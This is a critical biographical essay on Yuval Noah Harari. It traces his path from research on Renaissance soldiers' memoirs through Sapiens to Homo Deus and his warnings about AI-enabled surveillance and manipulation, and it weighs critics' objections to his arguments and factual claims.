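# Yuval Noah Harari: from military historian to public voice on AI

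## The historian of war: Jerusalem, Oxford and soldiers' memoirs

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who became famous with *Sapiens*, a one-volume history of the human species. He trained as a historian of war but now speaks in public mainly about artificial intelligence. Much of what he says about AI concerns what people believe and whose word they accept. He first studied these questions in soldiers' memoirs, a much smaller field.

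### Jerusalem and Oxford

Harari entered the Hebrew University in 1993, at seventeen, through a programme that let high-achieving students defer compulsory military service. He never completed that service. He specialised in medieval and military history, and for a class taught by the medievalist Benjamin Kedar he wrote a paper, later published in a peer-reviewed journal, on the Turcopoles, mounted troops who fought in the armies of the crusader states. Harari used sources from several centuries to argue that many cavalrymen in those armies were light cavalry, whereas historians had assumed that most wore heavy armour. If he was right, crusader commanders had far more men suited to scouting, raiding and pursuit than historians had thought. In Ian Parker's 2020 New Yorker profile of Harari, reposted by the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University (CFHU), Kedar said the paper "was absolutely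 original, and really a breakthrough".

In 1998 Harari moved to Oxford to write a doctorate under Steven Gunn. The thesis, *History and I*, is about how soldiers who wrote memoirs between about 1450 and 1600 connected the history of their wars with their sense of who they were. The Hebrew University's page *Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* dates the degree to 2002. Harari remembers returning to Jerusalem in 2001, during the second intifada, so he was probably home before Oxford formally awarded it.

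"Military historian" describes Harari's research better than "medievalist", the label people often give him. He trained as a medievalist and has taught courses on the crusades and the medieval world, and the Turcopoles paper is medieval history. But his thesis begins around 1450, where many medievalists stop, and his most ambitious academic book runs to the year 2000.

Harari came back wanting to write a history of gay experience in Israel. Kedar says he gave him a hard look and told him to wait until he had tenure. Harari took the advice and kept studying war.

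### What the memoirists left out

The thesis became his first book, *Renaissance Military Memoirs* (2004). It is based on texts, mostly French, in which fighting men of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries wrote down what they had done. Harari gives six criteria for what counts as a military memoir, then asks what these men thought was worth recording and what their choice reveals about how they understood history and themselves.

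Renaissance military memoirs mostly don't describe what war was like for the person writing, as a modern reader would expect. Deanna Pellerano, in *Harari, Renaissance Military Memoirs*, a part-by-part summary of the book, picks out the passages on thirst, dysentery and wounds. The memoirists mention these things flatly and impersonally, like any other facts of the campaign, and give few intimate details. They supply many names and numbers but show little interest in causes, so one event follows another with little explanation.

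Harari argues that the memoirists wrote to commemorate deeds, not to instruct other soldiers or explore an inner life. They thought a memorable deed deserved a record simply because it was memorable, and Harari links this idea of history to how they understood life itself. The thesis title connects "history" and "I" because a man's identity lay in the deeds that earned him a place in the record. Deciding whom to name was also political. Most of the memoirists were nobles or wrote with noble values, and they recorded their own deeds while leaving out the peasants and foot soldiers who suffered much of the violence.

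Harari is careful about the memoirists' truthfulness. They insist that they were there and that they write plainly, but they share no standard of accuracy, and they insist partly to win the reader's trust. Donald J. Kagay, reviewing *Renaissance Military Memoirs* (2005) for De Re Militari, a society of medieval military historians, approved of this caution because old soldiers exaggerate and sometimes lie. He called the book a fine monograph, well organised and well written. Its publisher, Boydell & Brewer, also quotes the *English Historical Review*, whose reviewer found it "informative and historiographically provocative", though publishers tend to select favourable quotations.

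Oddly, however, Kagay writes in his review that Harari puts Bernal Díaz, who marched with Cortés, on a single continuum with Ron Kovic, the paralysed Vietnam veteran, and treats both as writing about how war changed them. Pellerano and the publisher both take the modern memoirs as a contrast, meant to show how strange the Renaissance ones are. Pellerano finds the comparisons out of place at times but thinks they work. Her reading is surely right, because Harari's next book about memoirs depends entirely on the contrast.

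### Eye-witnesses and flesh-witnesses

If Renaissance soldiers did not claim that battle had taught them a deep truth, as modern veterans constantly do, the claim must have appeared later. In *The Ultimate Experience* (2008), Harari tries to find out when. M. R. Geldof sets out the book's argument at length in a 2012 review for De Re Militari.

For the medieval and Renaissance soldier, war was a means to some end or an honourable way of life. It tested courage and endurance, and the model for bearing pain was the martyr, who suffers calmly. Harari's examples include St Martin and Ignatius Loyola, who were soldiers before they were saints, and whose accounts place the life-changing moment in religious experience without connecting it to combat. Late in the seventeenth century, memoirists began to write more about the body, and then about thoughts and feelings, so that a reader could share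 them at second hand. Harari ties this to a growing trust in the senses as a source of knowledge, and for the eighteenth century to Rousseau, Kant and the Romantic reaction against rationalism. After Napoleon, memoirists everywhere described combat as revealing truths to those who went through it, although they disagreed completely about what the truths were. Ernst Jünger, the German author of *Storm of Steel*, and Erich Maria Remarque, who wrote *All Quiet on the Western Front*, drew very different conclusions from the same war.

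Harari calls the authority that such writers claim "flesh-witnessing". He developed the term in two articles, the better known of which is "Armchairs, Coffee and Authority: Eye-witnesses and Flesh-witnesses Speak about War, 1100–2000" (2010). Its companion piece, *Scholars, Eyewitnesses, and Flesh-Witnesses of War* (Harari, 2009), gives the clearer definitions. There, an eye-witness claims factual authority from having observed events, while a flesh-witness claims experiential authority from having undergone them.

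The difference matters because it affects the scholar's authority. When an eye-witness reports that the cavalry charged at noon, a historian can weigh the report against others and perhaps reject it without losing standing. Harari therefore calls eye-witnesses "relatively docile". A flesh-witness holds that only someone who has been under fire can understand it, and archival work cannot answer that claim because documents cannot supply the experience. To the scholar, Harari writes, such a person is "a rival authority" and never merely a source. He wants scholars to notice that they are in a power struggle, but declines to say which side should win.

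Harari's test case in the 2009 article is the novel *All Quiet on the Western Front*. Readers have treated it as an authority on the trenches for most of a century, even though its narrator is an invented soldier who cannot be an eyewitness. Whatever authority the book has therefore cannot rest on the accuracy of its facts.

Bernal Díaz's memoir fits Harari's distinction only in part. Díaz wrote his *True History of the Conquest of New Spain* as an old man, partly out of irritation with Francisco López de Gómara, a learned chronicler who had described the conquest of Mexico without ever having been there. Díaz, who had been there, complains that Gómara has the facts wrong, including the numbers, the names and who did what. This is purely an eye-witness's claim, as Harari's account of the period predicts. But Harari calls such claims docile, and Díaz's is not at all docile, since he is attacking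 a scholar. At most, the word fits because Díaz disputes facts, which a scholar can contest with better evidence.

Díaz also writes about fear. After he had watched the Aztecs sacrifice captured comrades, he felt dread before going into battle. He is describing an experience of the flesh, but he doesn't suggest that it gave him an insight that Gómara lacked, and he moves on to the next fight. The distinction therefore holds as one between claims to authority. It would fail as a way of sorting texts by whether they contain bodily suffering, because it would group Díaz with Kovic, which may be why Kagay did so.

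Geldof admires the range of Harari's sources and the close attention to literary form, and calls the book ambitious and thought-provoking. He objects to how it explains the change. Harari warns that he is "more interested in explaining what happened than why it happened", but Geldof notes that he still offers a cause, the culture of sensibility and Romanticism. Geldof thinks Harari gives too little weight to changes in how armies were run and in who was writing. He adds that Harari overlooks an earlier shift in elite values, from prowess towards a gentler idea of valour in the late sixteenth century, even though it appears in texts Harari used. He also finds anachronisms in the book's comparisons of medieval and modern accounts, because it does not keep strictly to chronology.

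The serious point is about who was writing. If early memoirists were mostly noblemen with a name to commemorate, and later ones were increasingly junior officers and privates, the tone of the genre could have changed a great deal without any influence from Rousseau. Harari knew about the change in authorship; his survey article *Military memoirs* gives special attention to the growing visibility of common soldiers and junior officers among the authors. Both causes could have played a part, but the reviews give little reason to think he separated them.

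### Commandos in the age of chivalry

Between his two books on memoirs, Harari published a livelier one, *Special Operations in the Age of Chivalry, 1100-1550* (2007), which applies a modern military category to the Middle Ages. He defines a special operation as a short combat action by a small force in a small area, "capable of achieving significant strategic or political results disproportional to the resources invested", and adds that such actions usually involve covert and unconventional methods. An analytical overview fills about a third of the book, and six case studies follow, from Antioch in 1098 to Provence in 1536.

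The last of these, the raid on the mill at Auriol, drew the most praise. Emperor Charles V had invaded Provence, and most of his army ate flour from that one mill. A small party of Gascons under Blaise de Monluc, a poor nobleman who later wrote memoirs of his own, destroyed it, and the invasion effectively collapsed. Other cases were failures, including an attempt to rescue King Baldwin II of Jerusalem in 1123 and a French plot to take Calais from the English in 1350, which relied on a traitor. In *The ancient art of fighting dirty* (Times Higher Education, 2007), Alan V. Murray, a medievalist at Leeds, found the cases uneven but the book as a whole useful to students and academics and enjoyable for everyone else.

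Other reviewers criticized Harari's definition of special operations. Matthieu Chan Tsin, in De Re Militari's review of *Special Operations in the Age of Chivalry, 1100-1550* (2011), pointed out that pitched battles were rare in this period and small raids were common. If small covert actions were the normal way to fight, it is hard to see what was special about them. Mark K. Vaughn (2010), in *Special Operations in the Age of Chivalry*, a review for the US Naval War College, made the same objection. He added that Harari never explains how he chose his examples, and that the opening chapter lists many of them with little analysis of their effects. One critic rejected the book's premise, arguing that people at the time already classed such exploits as ruses of war and that there was no gap in the literature to fill.

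Most medieval raids only burned a village or stole some cattle, so Harari could partly answer that requiring a disproportionate result excludes many of them. But that requirement concerns only the outcome, and Vaughn notes that planners of modern special operations intend the strategic effect and usually send specially trained men to achieve it. He and Chan Tsin both thought two cases held up well by that stricter standard: Auriol, and the killing of King Conrad of Jerusalem in 1192 by the Nizaris, the sect known as the Assassins. They also liked the prose. Vaughn thought the book was aimed more at general readers than at scholars, and that it succeeded as popular history.

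### His standing, and the pull of larger questions

Harari won the Hebrew University's Polonsky Prize for Creativity and Originality in 2009 and 2012. "Armchairs, Coffee and Authority" won him the Moncado Prize in 2011; the Society for Military History's *The Vandervort Prizes* lists it among four winning articles from the previous year's *Journal of Military History*. He joined the Young Israeli Academy of Sciences in 2012, according to Edge.

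Specialists still read Harari's work on memoirs. The survey article has 54 citations in the Scopus database, a respectable number for military history, and Troels Astrup, writing in Danish on the historiography of war, discusses *The Ultimate Experience* alongside books by Joanna Bourke and John A. Lynn. Idan Sherer, who now teaches at Ben-Gurion University, told Parker that Harari would have been a prominent scholar had he stayed with the military history of the period: "I don't think the prominent scholar, but definitely one of them". Sherer is Harari's former student and research assistant, and Kedar taught Harari, so neither is a neutral judge. But reviewers who had no connection to Harari gave a similar picture of a productive historian with original questions, who was inclined to stretch a category further than the evidence supported.

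At Oxford, Harari was already reading beyond the period of his thesis. Gunn remembers telling him in meeting after meeting that the material on people flying helicopters in Vietnam was very interesting, and that he could see why Harari needed to read it, but that the thesis had to be nearly all about battles in sixteenth-century Italy. Harari did not discuss the Vietnam memoirs at length until *The Ultimate Experience*.

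At Oxford he also read *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), in which Jared Diamond explains the unequal fortunes of continents by their geography and by the plants and animals people could domesticate there. Harari calls the book "a complete life-changer". Its reach impressed him, as did the discovery that a scholar could publish such work: "You could actually write such books!" He has said that as a boy he promised himself he would try to understand the big picture. From 2003 he could attempt this in an undergraduate course he taught on the history of the world.

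Diamond opens his book with a conversation he once had with a politician in Papua New Guinea. Harari did not follow this example when he wrote his own book on that scale. He kept himself out of the story, and he thinks this may be because he had studied soldiers' memoirs. He told Parker that studying them had taught him "how dangerous it is to make personal experience your main basis for authority".

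## Sapiens and the idea of shared fictions

### From lecture notes to best-seller

*Sapiens* grew out of the world-history course that Harari began teaching in 2003. Kedar says traditional historians disapproved of such courses and joked that a student who looked out of the window would miss the French Revolution. Harari was an uncomfortable speaker and tended to write his lectures out in full. He started handing out the scripts so that students would listen instead of transcribing. In the profile that CFHU reposted, he recalls that the scripts "started circulating, even among students who were not in my class", which made him think they might make a book. In 2008 he began turning the twenty lectures into twenty chapters. He expected to sell the book to a few students elsewhere and perhaps "a couple of history buffs".

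The Hebrew edition, *A Brief History of Humankind*, came out in June 2011 and became a best-seller in Israel, but at first no foreign publisher wanted it. Harari translated it himself. He and his husband, Itzik Yahav, sold the translation on Amazon as a print-on-demand book, with Yahav's illustrations and Harari's Gmail address on the title page. It sold fewer than 2,000 copies. In 2013 Yahav persuaded the literary agent Deborah Harris to take the book on. She proposed edits and recommended hiring a translator. The British auction for the revised manuscript opened with 22 publishers. Harris says she got insulting rejections from the United States, such as "Who does this man think he is?" Harvill Secker published *Sapiens* in Britain in 2014. HarperCollins, which had paid significantly less, published the American edition.

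Mark Zuckerberg then picked the book for his online reading club. John Sexton, whose hostile review appeared in The New Atlantis in 2015, thought this could not have hurt sales, but noted that the jacket already advertised an international best-seller. Bill Gates praised Harari on his blog as one of the writers "who try to connect the dots". Barack Obama told CNN in 2016 that *Sapiens* had given him a sense of perspective, as the pyramids of Giza had. Harris remembers the reviews coming first, "and then Obama. And Gates", and says the book began to reach people who read only one book a year. The book was already selling when the three men praised it, and it is hard to say how many copies they added.

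Parker put sales of *Sapiens* at more than 12 million in February 2020. The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan, in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), gives a figure of over 13 million by 2019, which doesn't fit well with Parker's lower figure for a later date. She puts combined sales of all Harari's books at over 23 million by July 2022.

### Talking about things that do not exist

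Harari organises *Sapiens* around three revolutions: the Cognitive Revolution about 70,000 years ago, the Agricultural Revolution about 12,000 years ago and the Scientific Revolution, which began about 500 years ago. He places the idea of shared fictions in the Cognitive Revolution but uses it to explain much of what came afterwards.

Harari starts from language, which he would later say AI had mastered. Many animals can warn each other about a lion, but he argues that only humans can say "The lion is the guardian spirit of our tribe", because only humans talk about kinds of things that nobody has ever seen, touched or smelled.

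Harari leads up to this by writing that all ape and monkey species have "vocal languages". Narayanan, who studied marmoset calls for a decade, objects that monkey calls carry information but are not language, which is a rule-bound system whose symbols refer to things in the world and to each other. She is right about how specialists use the word, but her correction doesn't undermine Harari's premise. He mentions animal calls only to show what more human language can do, and she agrees that human language is unique.

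Harari's use of the word "fiction" is more problematic. He applies it to spirits and gods, and also to money, nations and companies. He excludes lies because a liar doesn't believe what he says, while people who share a fiction generally do. But he doesn't distinguish between a myth, which believers take to be true of the world, and a social construct such as the office of prime minister, which exists because people agree to treat somebody as holding it.

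The anthropologist C. R. Hallpike (2017) focuses on this gap in *A Response to Yuval Harari's 'Sapiens'*. He thinks Harari has confused what is immaterial with what is untrue. Nobody can see or touch a prime minister as such, only a human being, but the office is not a fiction like Santa Claus. If being immaterial made something a fiction, Hallpike argues, then zero and the square root of minus one would be fictions, along with all the science that depends on mathematics.

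Harari defends the word "fiction" by saying he was writing for ordinary readers. "I would almost always go for the day-to-day word", he told Parker, even when the professional term is a bit more accurate. This is not a good answer, because "fiction" is more than a simpler way of saying "social construct". In everyday speech it implies falsehood, so a reader who learns that money is a fiction has apparently learned something much more startling than that money is a social construct. Some of the book's excitement probably comes from that choice of word.

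### How a company exists

Harari then moves from language to cooperation. Chimpanzees cooperate flexibly, but only with animals they know well, while ants and bees cooperate in huge numbers, but in fixed ways. In his view, humans can cooperate both flexibly and in huge numbers because strangers can act on the same story. Two Catholics who have never met can go on crusade together, or pay for a hospital, because both believe that God took human flesh and died for their sins.

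His main modern example is the car maker Peugeot, which he concludes exists in the shared imagination. A disaster could destroy every one of its cars and factories, and the company could still borrow money and rebuild. It could also replace all its workers and managers. But if a judge dissolved Peugeot, the company would be gone even though the factories and workers were still there. Harari writes that Armand Peugeot created his company much as priests and sorcerers have created gods. Under French law, a new company exists once a lawyer has drawn up and signed the right documents, and everybody who accepts the law then treats it as something that can own property, take on debt and appear in court. People with a grievance sue the company rather than its founder, so investors risk only the money they put in, and thousands of strangers can pool their savings and labour.

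Hallpike replies that Harari confuses beliefs with conventions. This is probably the best objection to the book. People who believe in ghosts never agreed to believe in them, but people deliberately created the limited company for a purpose, as they did the British rule of driving on the left.

One way to test Hallpike's distinction is to ask what happens when people learn that something they believe in is a human invention. A crusader who became convinced that God had never taken human form would have lost his reason for going. A French lawyer already knows that Peugeot exists only because of the legal code, and still drafts its contracts. Money is similar. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she correctly expects her suppliers to accept it. Such expectations keep the note in circulation, and nobody has to believe anything false about the paper.

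A good deal of Harari's argument survives this. Peugeot and the euro would vanish if enough people stopped treating them as real, and a mountain would not. That dependence on other people's belief is all he needs to explain how strangers cooperate, and it holds for gods and companies alike. It doesn't follow that people who use money are deluded, although his comparison with sorcery suggests it. When Parker asked whether he really meant it, Harari laughed and compared fictions to the weak force, which in his telling keeps the whole universe from falling apart despite its name. (The weak force actually makes subatomic particles decay, as Parker points out.)

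Parker suspects that Harari was extrapolating from his own life. As a teenager Harari was a fervent nationalist, then tried to will himself into religious faith ("I was very keen to believe"), but neither lasted. In 2000, halfway through his doctorate, he took up Vipassana, a Buddhist form of meditation. He denies that he consciously tried to spread Buddhist ideas in *Sapiens*, but he accepts that meditation shaped his thinking, and says part of the task was to show that nations, money and religions are impermanent. This may be why the difference between a god and a company matters so little to him, since people take both to be permanent and both are products of history.

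### Are human rights like money?

Harari counts human rights among these shared fictions. "Liberal rights exist only in our collective imagination", he writes. *Yuval Noah Harari*, on the Catholic site Word on Fire, quotes a talk in which he says that if you cut a person open you will find a heart, kidneys and neurons, but no rights. He adds that rights may be "very good stories". In *Sapiens* he compares the American Declaration of Independence, which holds that all men are equal, with the Code of Hammurabi, which ranks the people of Babylon as superiors, commoners and slaves. He concludes that "they are both wrong".

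Harari's argument that an autopsy would find no human rights is weak, since an autopsy would not find a mortgage either. As Word on Fire replies, no advocate of human rights thinks that rights are objects inside the body.

Harari's comparison of human rights with companies such as Peugeot does not show that rights depend on shared belief. A company that nobody recognises does not exist. But people who believe in human rights say that a Babylonian slave had a right to freedom, and that the slave's owner was violating it, even if nobody in Babylon thought so. They may be mistaken that rights exist independently of shared belief, but Harari needs a separate argument to show this.

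Harari does offer an argument from biology. He writes that liberalism inherited the Christian idea of a free and eternal soul, but that scientists have found no soul, only hormones, genes and synapses, which they increasingly say determine behaviour "rather than" free will. Zangwill (2024), in *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology*, objects to "rather than", because free choice might consist of hormones and synapses, in which case finding them would not count against it. He holds that acting freely means acting on reasons. He sees evidence that humans do this in their efforts to be consistent and their discomfort at holding contradictory beliefs, and he argues from this that rights can have a basis in human nature. His criticism of Harari's argument is stronger than his own theory, because he moves rather quickly from the ability to reason to the possession of rights, and he grants that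 his positive case may not be decisive.

The philosopher Mike W. Martin, in *Compassion with Justice* (2020), argues that Harari misunderstands human rights, gives science too large a role in moral questions, and never reconciles his moral passion with his moral scepticism. Martin finds in Harari's books an ethics that prizes compassion but neglects justice. Harari's claim that modern industrial farming "might well be the greatest crime in history" illustrates the charge of inconsistency. Most people do not regard such farming as a crime, so he must be judging it by a standard that holds regardless of what most people believe. Yet he denies that human rights hold in this way. Sexton noticed the same inconsistency and attributed it to a lingering sense of sin. Harari could answer that an animal's pain is real in a way that a right is not, but examining a body would not show that pain is bad,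 any more than it would reveal a right.

### Cooperation, dominance and the factual errors

Harari concludes that large-scale cooperation made humans the dominant animal. A species that can organise in the thousands will beat those that cannot, and in his account *Homo sapiens* drove other human species and many large mammals to extinction before building empires.

Hallpike accepts much of what Harari says about the extinctions but doubts that stories explain human cooperation. He cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello's studies of infants, in which children of 14 to 18 months spontaneously helped adult strangers with a problem. Chimpanzees, in Hallpike's account, did not. Infants of about that age also understand that a game has rules and can swap roles in it. Children therefore seem ready to cooperate under rules before they can follow any myth. This is a serious rival account of how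 cooperation begins, but a toddler's help for one stranger explains less about how ten thousand strangers come to obey the same king.

Harari thinks stories were not enough to run a large kingdom, because rulers also had to tax. He argues that taxing hundreds of thousands of people meant storing more figures about incomes, payments and debts than any brain could hold. He concludes that before writing, any society that grew past a certain size collapsed. Hallpike's counterexample is Buganda, an East African kingdom of about two million people with no writing. When the palace ran low, the king sent messengers to collect a fixed number of cattle from each of the greater chiefs, goats and hoes from lesser ones, and cowry shells and barkcloth from peasants. The district chiefs and their subordinates were supposed to know how many men they had under them, so no single person had to remember all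 the figures. Hallpike is right, and Harari's error matters because his claim is a general one about how far human cooperation can grow.

Hallpike's criticism is weaker on Sumerian arithmetic. Harari describes it as a combination of base 6 and base 10, and Hallpike corrects this to base 60 with a sub-base of 10. The Sumerian number signs stood for 1, 10, 60, 600 and 3,600, so each was worth alternately ten times and six times the one before. Hallpike gives the standard description, but Harari's loosely describes the same pattern.

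Narayanan consulted other scientists and reports errors she calls numerous and substantial. One of the scientists, the biologist Hjalmar Turesson, objected to a line about chimpanzees fighting side by side against cheetahs. The two species live in different parts of Africa, and Turesson supposes that Harari meant leopards. Leopards do share the chimpanzees' forests, so the correction looks sound, but the error does not affect Harari's argument. Narayanan's wider complaint, as the biologist Jerry Coyne summarised it in *A critique of Yuval Harari's popular-science writing* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022), is that nobody fact-checks Harari's books even though important people take him seriously.

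Such criticism came late and did the book little harm. Parker notes that neither the *New York Times* nor the *New York Review of Books* reviewed *Sapiens* on publication. Gunn, Harari's former supervisor, thinks the book's scale protected it. Earlier popularisers of world history, such as Arnold Toynbee, worked on a shorter timescale, where specialists could scoff. Gunn says Harari "leapfrogs" them by asking questions so large that nobody can point to one bit and call it wrong: "Nobody's an expert on the meaning of everything". This helps explain the silence, but it is a weaker excuse for the mistakes, since the book also covers subjects that do have experts, such as Buganda.

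Harari does not claim that kind of expertise. He was astonished that the early pages on the various human species excited readers so much. "I thought, This is so banal!" he told Parker, adding that he "did zero new research" and had only presented common knowledge in a new way. Part of Hallpike's verdict is that where Harari's facts are broadly right, they are not new, and Harari would apparently agree with that part. But the claim that large kingdoms collapsed without writing was not common knowledge among people who study early states.

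### Designing the next species

Specialists had even less to check in the final chapters, where Harari turns to the future for the first time. He argues that for 70,000 years people have changed how they live by changing their stories, while their bodies and brains stayed much the same. Biological engineering, cyborg engineering (which joins living bodies to machines) and computing could now change people themselves. Humans might replace natural selection with deliberate design, and words such as "love" and "hate" might mean nothing to their successors. He adds that "what seems to be just around the corner may never materialise". Chris Knight, reviewing *Sapiens* for Times Higher Education in 2014, took the message to be that humanity will probably go extinct and that its best hope may be to upload brains to hard drives.

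Harari argues briefly that genetic engineering could change human abilities and desires. He writes that both have a genetic basis and that the human genome is no more complex than that of mice and voles. If geneticists can make genius mice and monogamous voles, he sees no reason why they could not make genius humans and faithful spouses. He puts the mouse genome at 2.5 billion bases and the human genome at 2.9 billion, a difference he gives as 14 per cent, though his figures make it 16 per cent. This error matters less than his assumption that a longer genome is more complex, since an onion has several times as much DNA as a person.

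Narayanan disputes the idea that a trait can be changed by editing its gene. Researchers have linked low activity of the MAO-A gene to aggression and violent crime. But children with low activity who grow up in loving homes very often thrive, and children who grow up in extremely abusive homes often become aggressive whatever their genes. Engineering peaceful humans would therefore require changing childhoods as well as DNA. Her argument casts doubt on easy promises about character, but it does not rule out editing genes for simpler traits or the machine-based approaches that Harari also describes.

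Harari ends *Sapiens* by worrying that humans have more power than ever but very little idea what to do with it, and writes that "we remain unsure of our goals". Hallpike asks who this "we" is. The book describes a history that nobody controlled, and no institution exists that could choose a direction for the species. By Harari's own theory, eight billion strangers could choose one together only if they first believed in a new shared fiction, and he does not say what it would be.

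## Homo Deus, 21 Lessons and Sapienship: the turn to technology

### From the last chapters of *Sapiens* to *Homo Deus*

Harari returned to the redesign of the human species in *Homo Deus*, published in Hebrew in 2015, in Britain in September 2016 and in the United States in February 2017. The Hebrew edition appeared only a year after *Sapiens* came out in English, so he had turned to technology early. In July 2015 Carole Cadwalladr interviewed him for the *Observer* under a headline about the start of the age of the cyborg. That September Philps (2015), in *Yuval Harari on how mankind is about to control evolution*, asked why a specialist in medieval warfare had written about the rise of the whole species. Harari answered that he had done so mainly because he realised that humankind was about to make perhaps the most important decisions in its history.

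His answer fits *Homo Deus* better than *Sapiens*, which began as lecture notes and discusses the future only in its last chapters. He more likely wrote a history of the species up to the present and then continued into the future.

### Organisms as algorithms

Harari begins *Homo Deus* by supposing that humanity, having largely brought famine, plague and war under control, will next pursue immortality, happiness and godlike powers. He then argues that the technologies developed in this pursuit could make most people unnecessary.

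The argument rests on the claim that organisms are algorithms, meaning that they turn information into decisions through a series of steps. One of Harari's examples is a baboon that sees bananas near a lion. The baboon has to weigh its hunger, the number of bananas, the distance to the tree and how alert the lion looks. It does this by feeling fear and appetite rather than by using numbers, and the stronger feeling decides whether it runs for the fruit. Baboons whose feelings led them to misjudge the odds left fewer descendants, so Harari regards a feeling as a calculation that natural selection has tuned. He thinks the same of human feelings, including those people rely on when they vote or marry.

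He adds that the result of a calculation doesn't depend on what the calculator is made of, so a wooden abacus and a plastic one give the same answer. If he is right on both points, being made of flesh doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead of machines at any task. A machine wouldn't have to be conscious to overtake them either. For example, a taxi passenger pays for the ride, which doesn't require a driver who can enjoy a song or a sunset.

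Harari's abacus example is undisputed, but it supports his argument only if a feeling is the same kind of thing as a sum. In the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Allan McCay challenged Harari's view of human choice as algorithmic. Also, even if an algorithm can describe what a baboon does, that doesn't make the baboon an algorithm, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make the storm a program. Harari leaves the matter open and ends the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms. His forecast about work doesn't depend on the answer, because a machine can beat a chess champion without copying the champion's brain.

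Spiked's review of *Homo Deus* (2016) attacked the book's conclusion for describing algorithms, which people design, as if they had "their own distinct wants and needs", and so turning humanity into "the object, not the subject, of history". The first complaint misses, since Harari's machines are not conscious and need not want anything. The second is better, because somebody has to decide that an algorithm will judge loan applications, and Harari says little about who decides or why others go along with it. *A Big History of the Future*, in the Sydney Review of Books, likewise observes that Harari doesn't speculate about just how the algorithms will remake society.

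### Dataism and the useless class

Harari uses the term Dataism for the outlook that would justify handing decisions over to algorithms. A Dataist judges anything, whether a person or a symphony, by what it contributes to the flow and processing of data. Harari's interviewer in Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'* called it a new ideology, and Harari places it in a long succession of authorities. Medieval Europeans looked for answers in scripture. Humanists told people to consult their own feelings, and Dataists would tell them to consult whichever algorithm has the most data about them.

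Harari's formula for the humanist stage is that knowledge equals experiences multiplied by sensitivity. He illustrates the change to humanism with war paintings, from battle scenes shown as a general would see them to Otto Dix's pictures of the trenches. He had already traced this history in soldiers' memoirs, and here he extends it to a whole civilisation. He thinks the humanist age, to which the flesh-witness belongs, may be ending.

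Harari describes Dataism without recommending it, and it isn't clear how many people believe in it. A driver who follows the phone's directions, for example, wants to get home and probably has no opinion about the value of data. Unlike the shared fictions of *Sapiens*, which need believers, Dataism seems to spread among people who have never heard of it, so it may be better described as a habit than an ideology.

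Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, defined the useless class, his other term from *Homo Deus*, as people who are useless to the economic and political system, though not to their friends and family. He imagined a fifty-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle. There are new jobs in designing software, or in teaching yoga to the engineers, but the driver may not be able to learn either in time. Even if he does, Harari expects that he will soon have to start again, because there will be "a cascade of ever bigger disruptions" and no new equilibrium. Harari thinks it is much worse to be irrelevant than exploited, presumably because an exploited worker can go on strike.

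In a conversation that Edge published in 2015, Harari suggested to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that states may stop providing medicine for the masses once armies and employers no longer need most people. He called this a serious possibility, not a prophecy. But rich countries already spend heavily on the health of retired people, who neither fight nor work, partly because retired people vote. Economic uselessness would therefore be most dangerous to people who had also lost their political power.

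### Hacking humans

Harari uses "hacking" a human to mean knowing someone's desires and weaknesses from data well enough to predict and steer that person better than they could themselves. At Davos in 2020 he expressed this as an equation, B x C x D = AHH!, in which B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data and AHH for the ability to hack humans.

Nobody can put numbers into the equation, but because its three terms are multiplied, the result is close to zero if any one of them is. The KGB could follow a man everywhere and collect reports on him. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) records Harari's argument, in an earlier Davos talk, that neither the KGB nor the Spanish Inquisition had the computing power or biological knowledge to work out what such a man felt. The Sociable's report on the same talk lists only two ingredients, computing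 power and biometric data, so Harari may have settled on the three-part version later.

Harari's most personal example is that he didn't realise he was gay until he was twenty-one. In the profile that CFHU reposted, he says that sophisticated AI might have detected it long before he was ready to recognise it himself. A camera that tracked a teenager's eyes, for instance, could record whether they rested longer on men or on women. The software would only have to be more accurate than the boy himself. An advertiser could then pick the model most likely to hold his attention, and a government that punished homosexuality could identify him before he had told anyone.

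This is a good example of detection, but steering people is harder. An advertiser who knows that a boy is gay may still fail to sell him a drink. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised this problem with Harari in 2019, citing studies that found fake news on social media had very small effects and mostly reached people who were already highly partisan. Harari's definition requires both knowledge and control, but his examples support knowledge much better than control.

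### Democracy, dictatorship and the missing cameras

In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), Harari applied these ideas to current politics. His friend Amir Fink says *Homo Deus* came directly out of Harari's teaching, whereas *21 Lessons* was "basically a collection of articles and responses to the present day".

Harari told National Geographic that the twentieth-century struggle between democracy and dictatorship was partly a contest between two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and power among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them. Concentration used to be a handicap because no central office could process all the information it received. Machine learning could make it an advantage, since an algorithm can often learn more from one large collection of data than from many small ones. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018),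 an essay for *The Atlantic* drawn from the book, therefore warned that AI could cancel many of democracy's practical advantages.

He also warned that democracy could be undermined without a dictator. In a talk at Google, Harari (2018) described free will as a myth on which both markets and voting rest. If somebody can produce the feelings that guide people's votes, an election mainly measures that person's skill. In a TED talk, Harari said that the enemies of liberal democracy already "hack our feelings of fear and hate and vanity".

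Harari found his most powerful audience at Davos. His husband Yahav, by then also his agent, had declined an invitation for 2017 because the proposed panels were "not good enough". A year later the organisers offered Harari a main-stage slot between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron, and he gave the talk *Will the Future Be Human?* (World Economic Forum, 2018).

When he returned in 2020, he asked the audience to imagine North Korea in twenty years, with a biometric bracelet on every wrist. Anyone who clapped and smiled during the leader's speech while the bracelet registered anger would be in the gulag the next day. He warned the rich that they would not be safe either, because Stalin's state had watched the party elite more closely than anyone else. He also said weaker countries might become "data colonies". Someone in San Francisco or Beijing who knew the medical and personal history of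 every politician, judge and journalist in a country could control it without sending soldiers. Harari said he was not talking about robots rebelling against humans, and that "far more primitive AI" would be enough.

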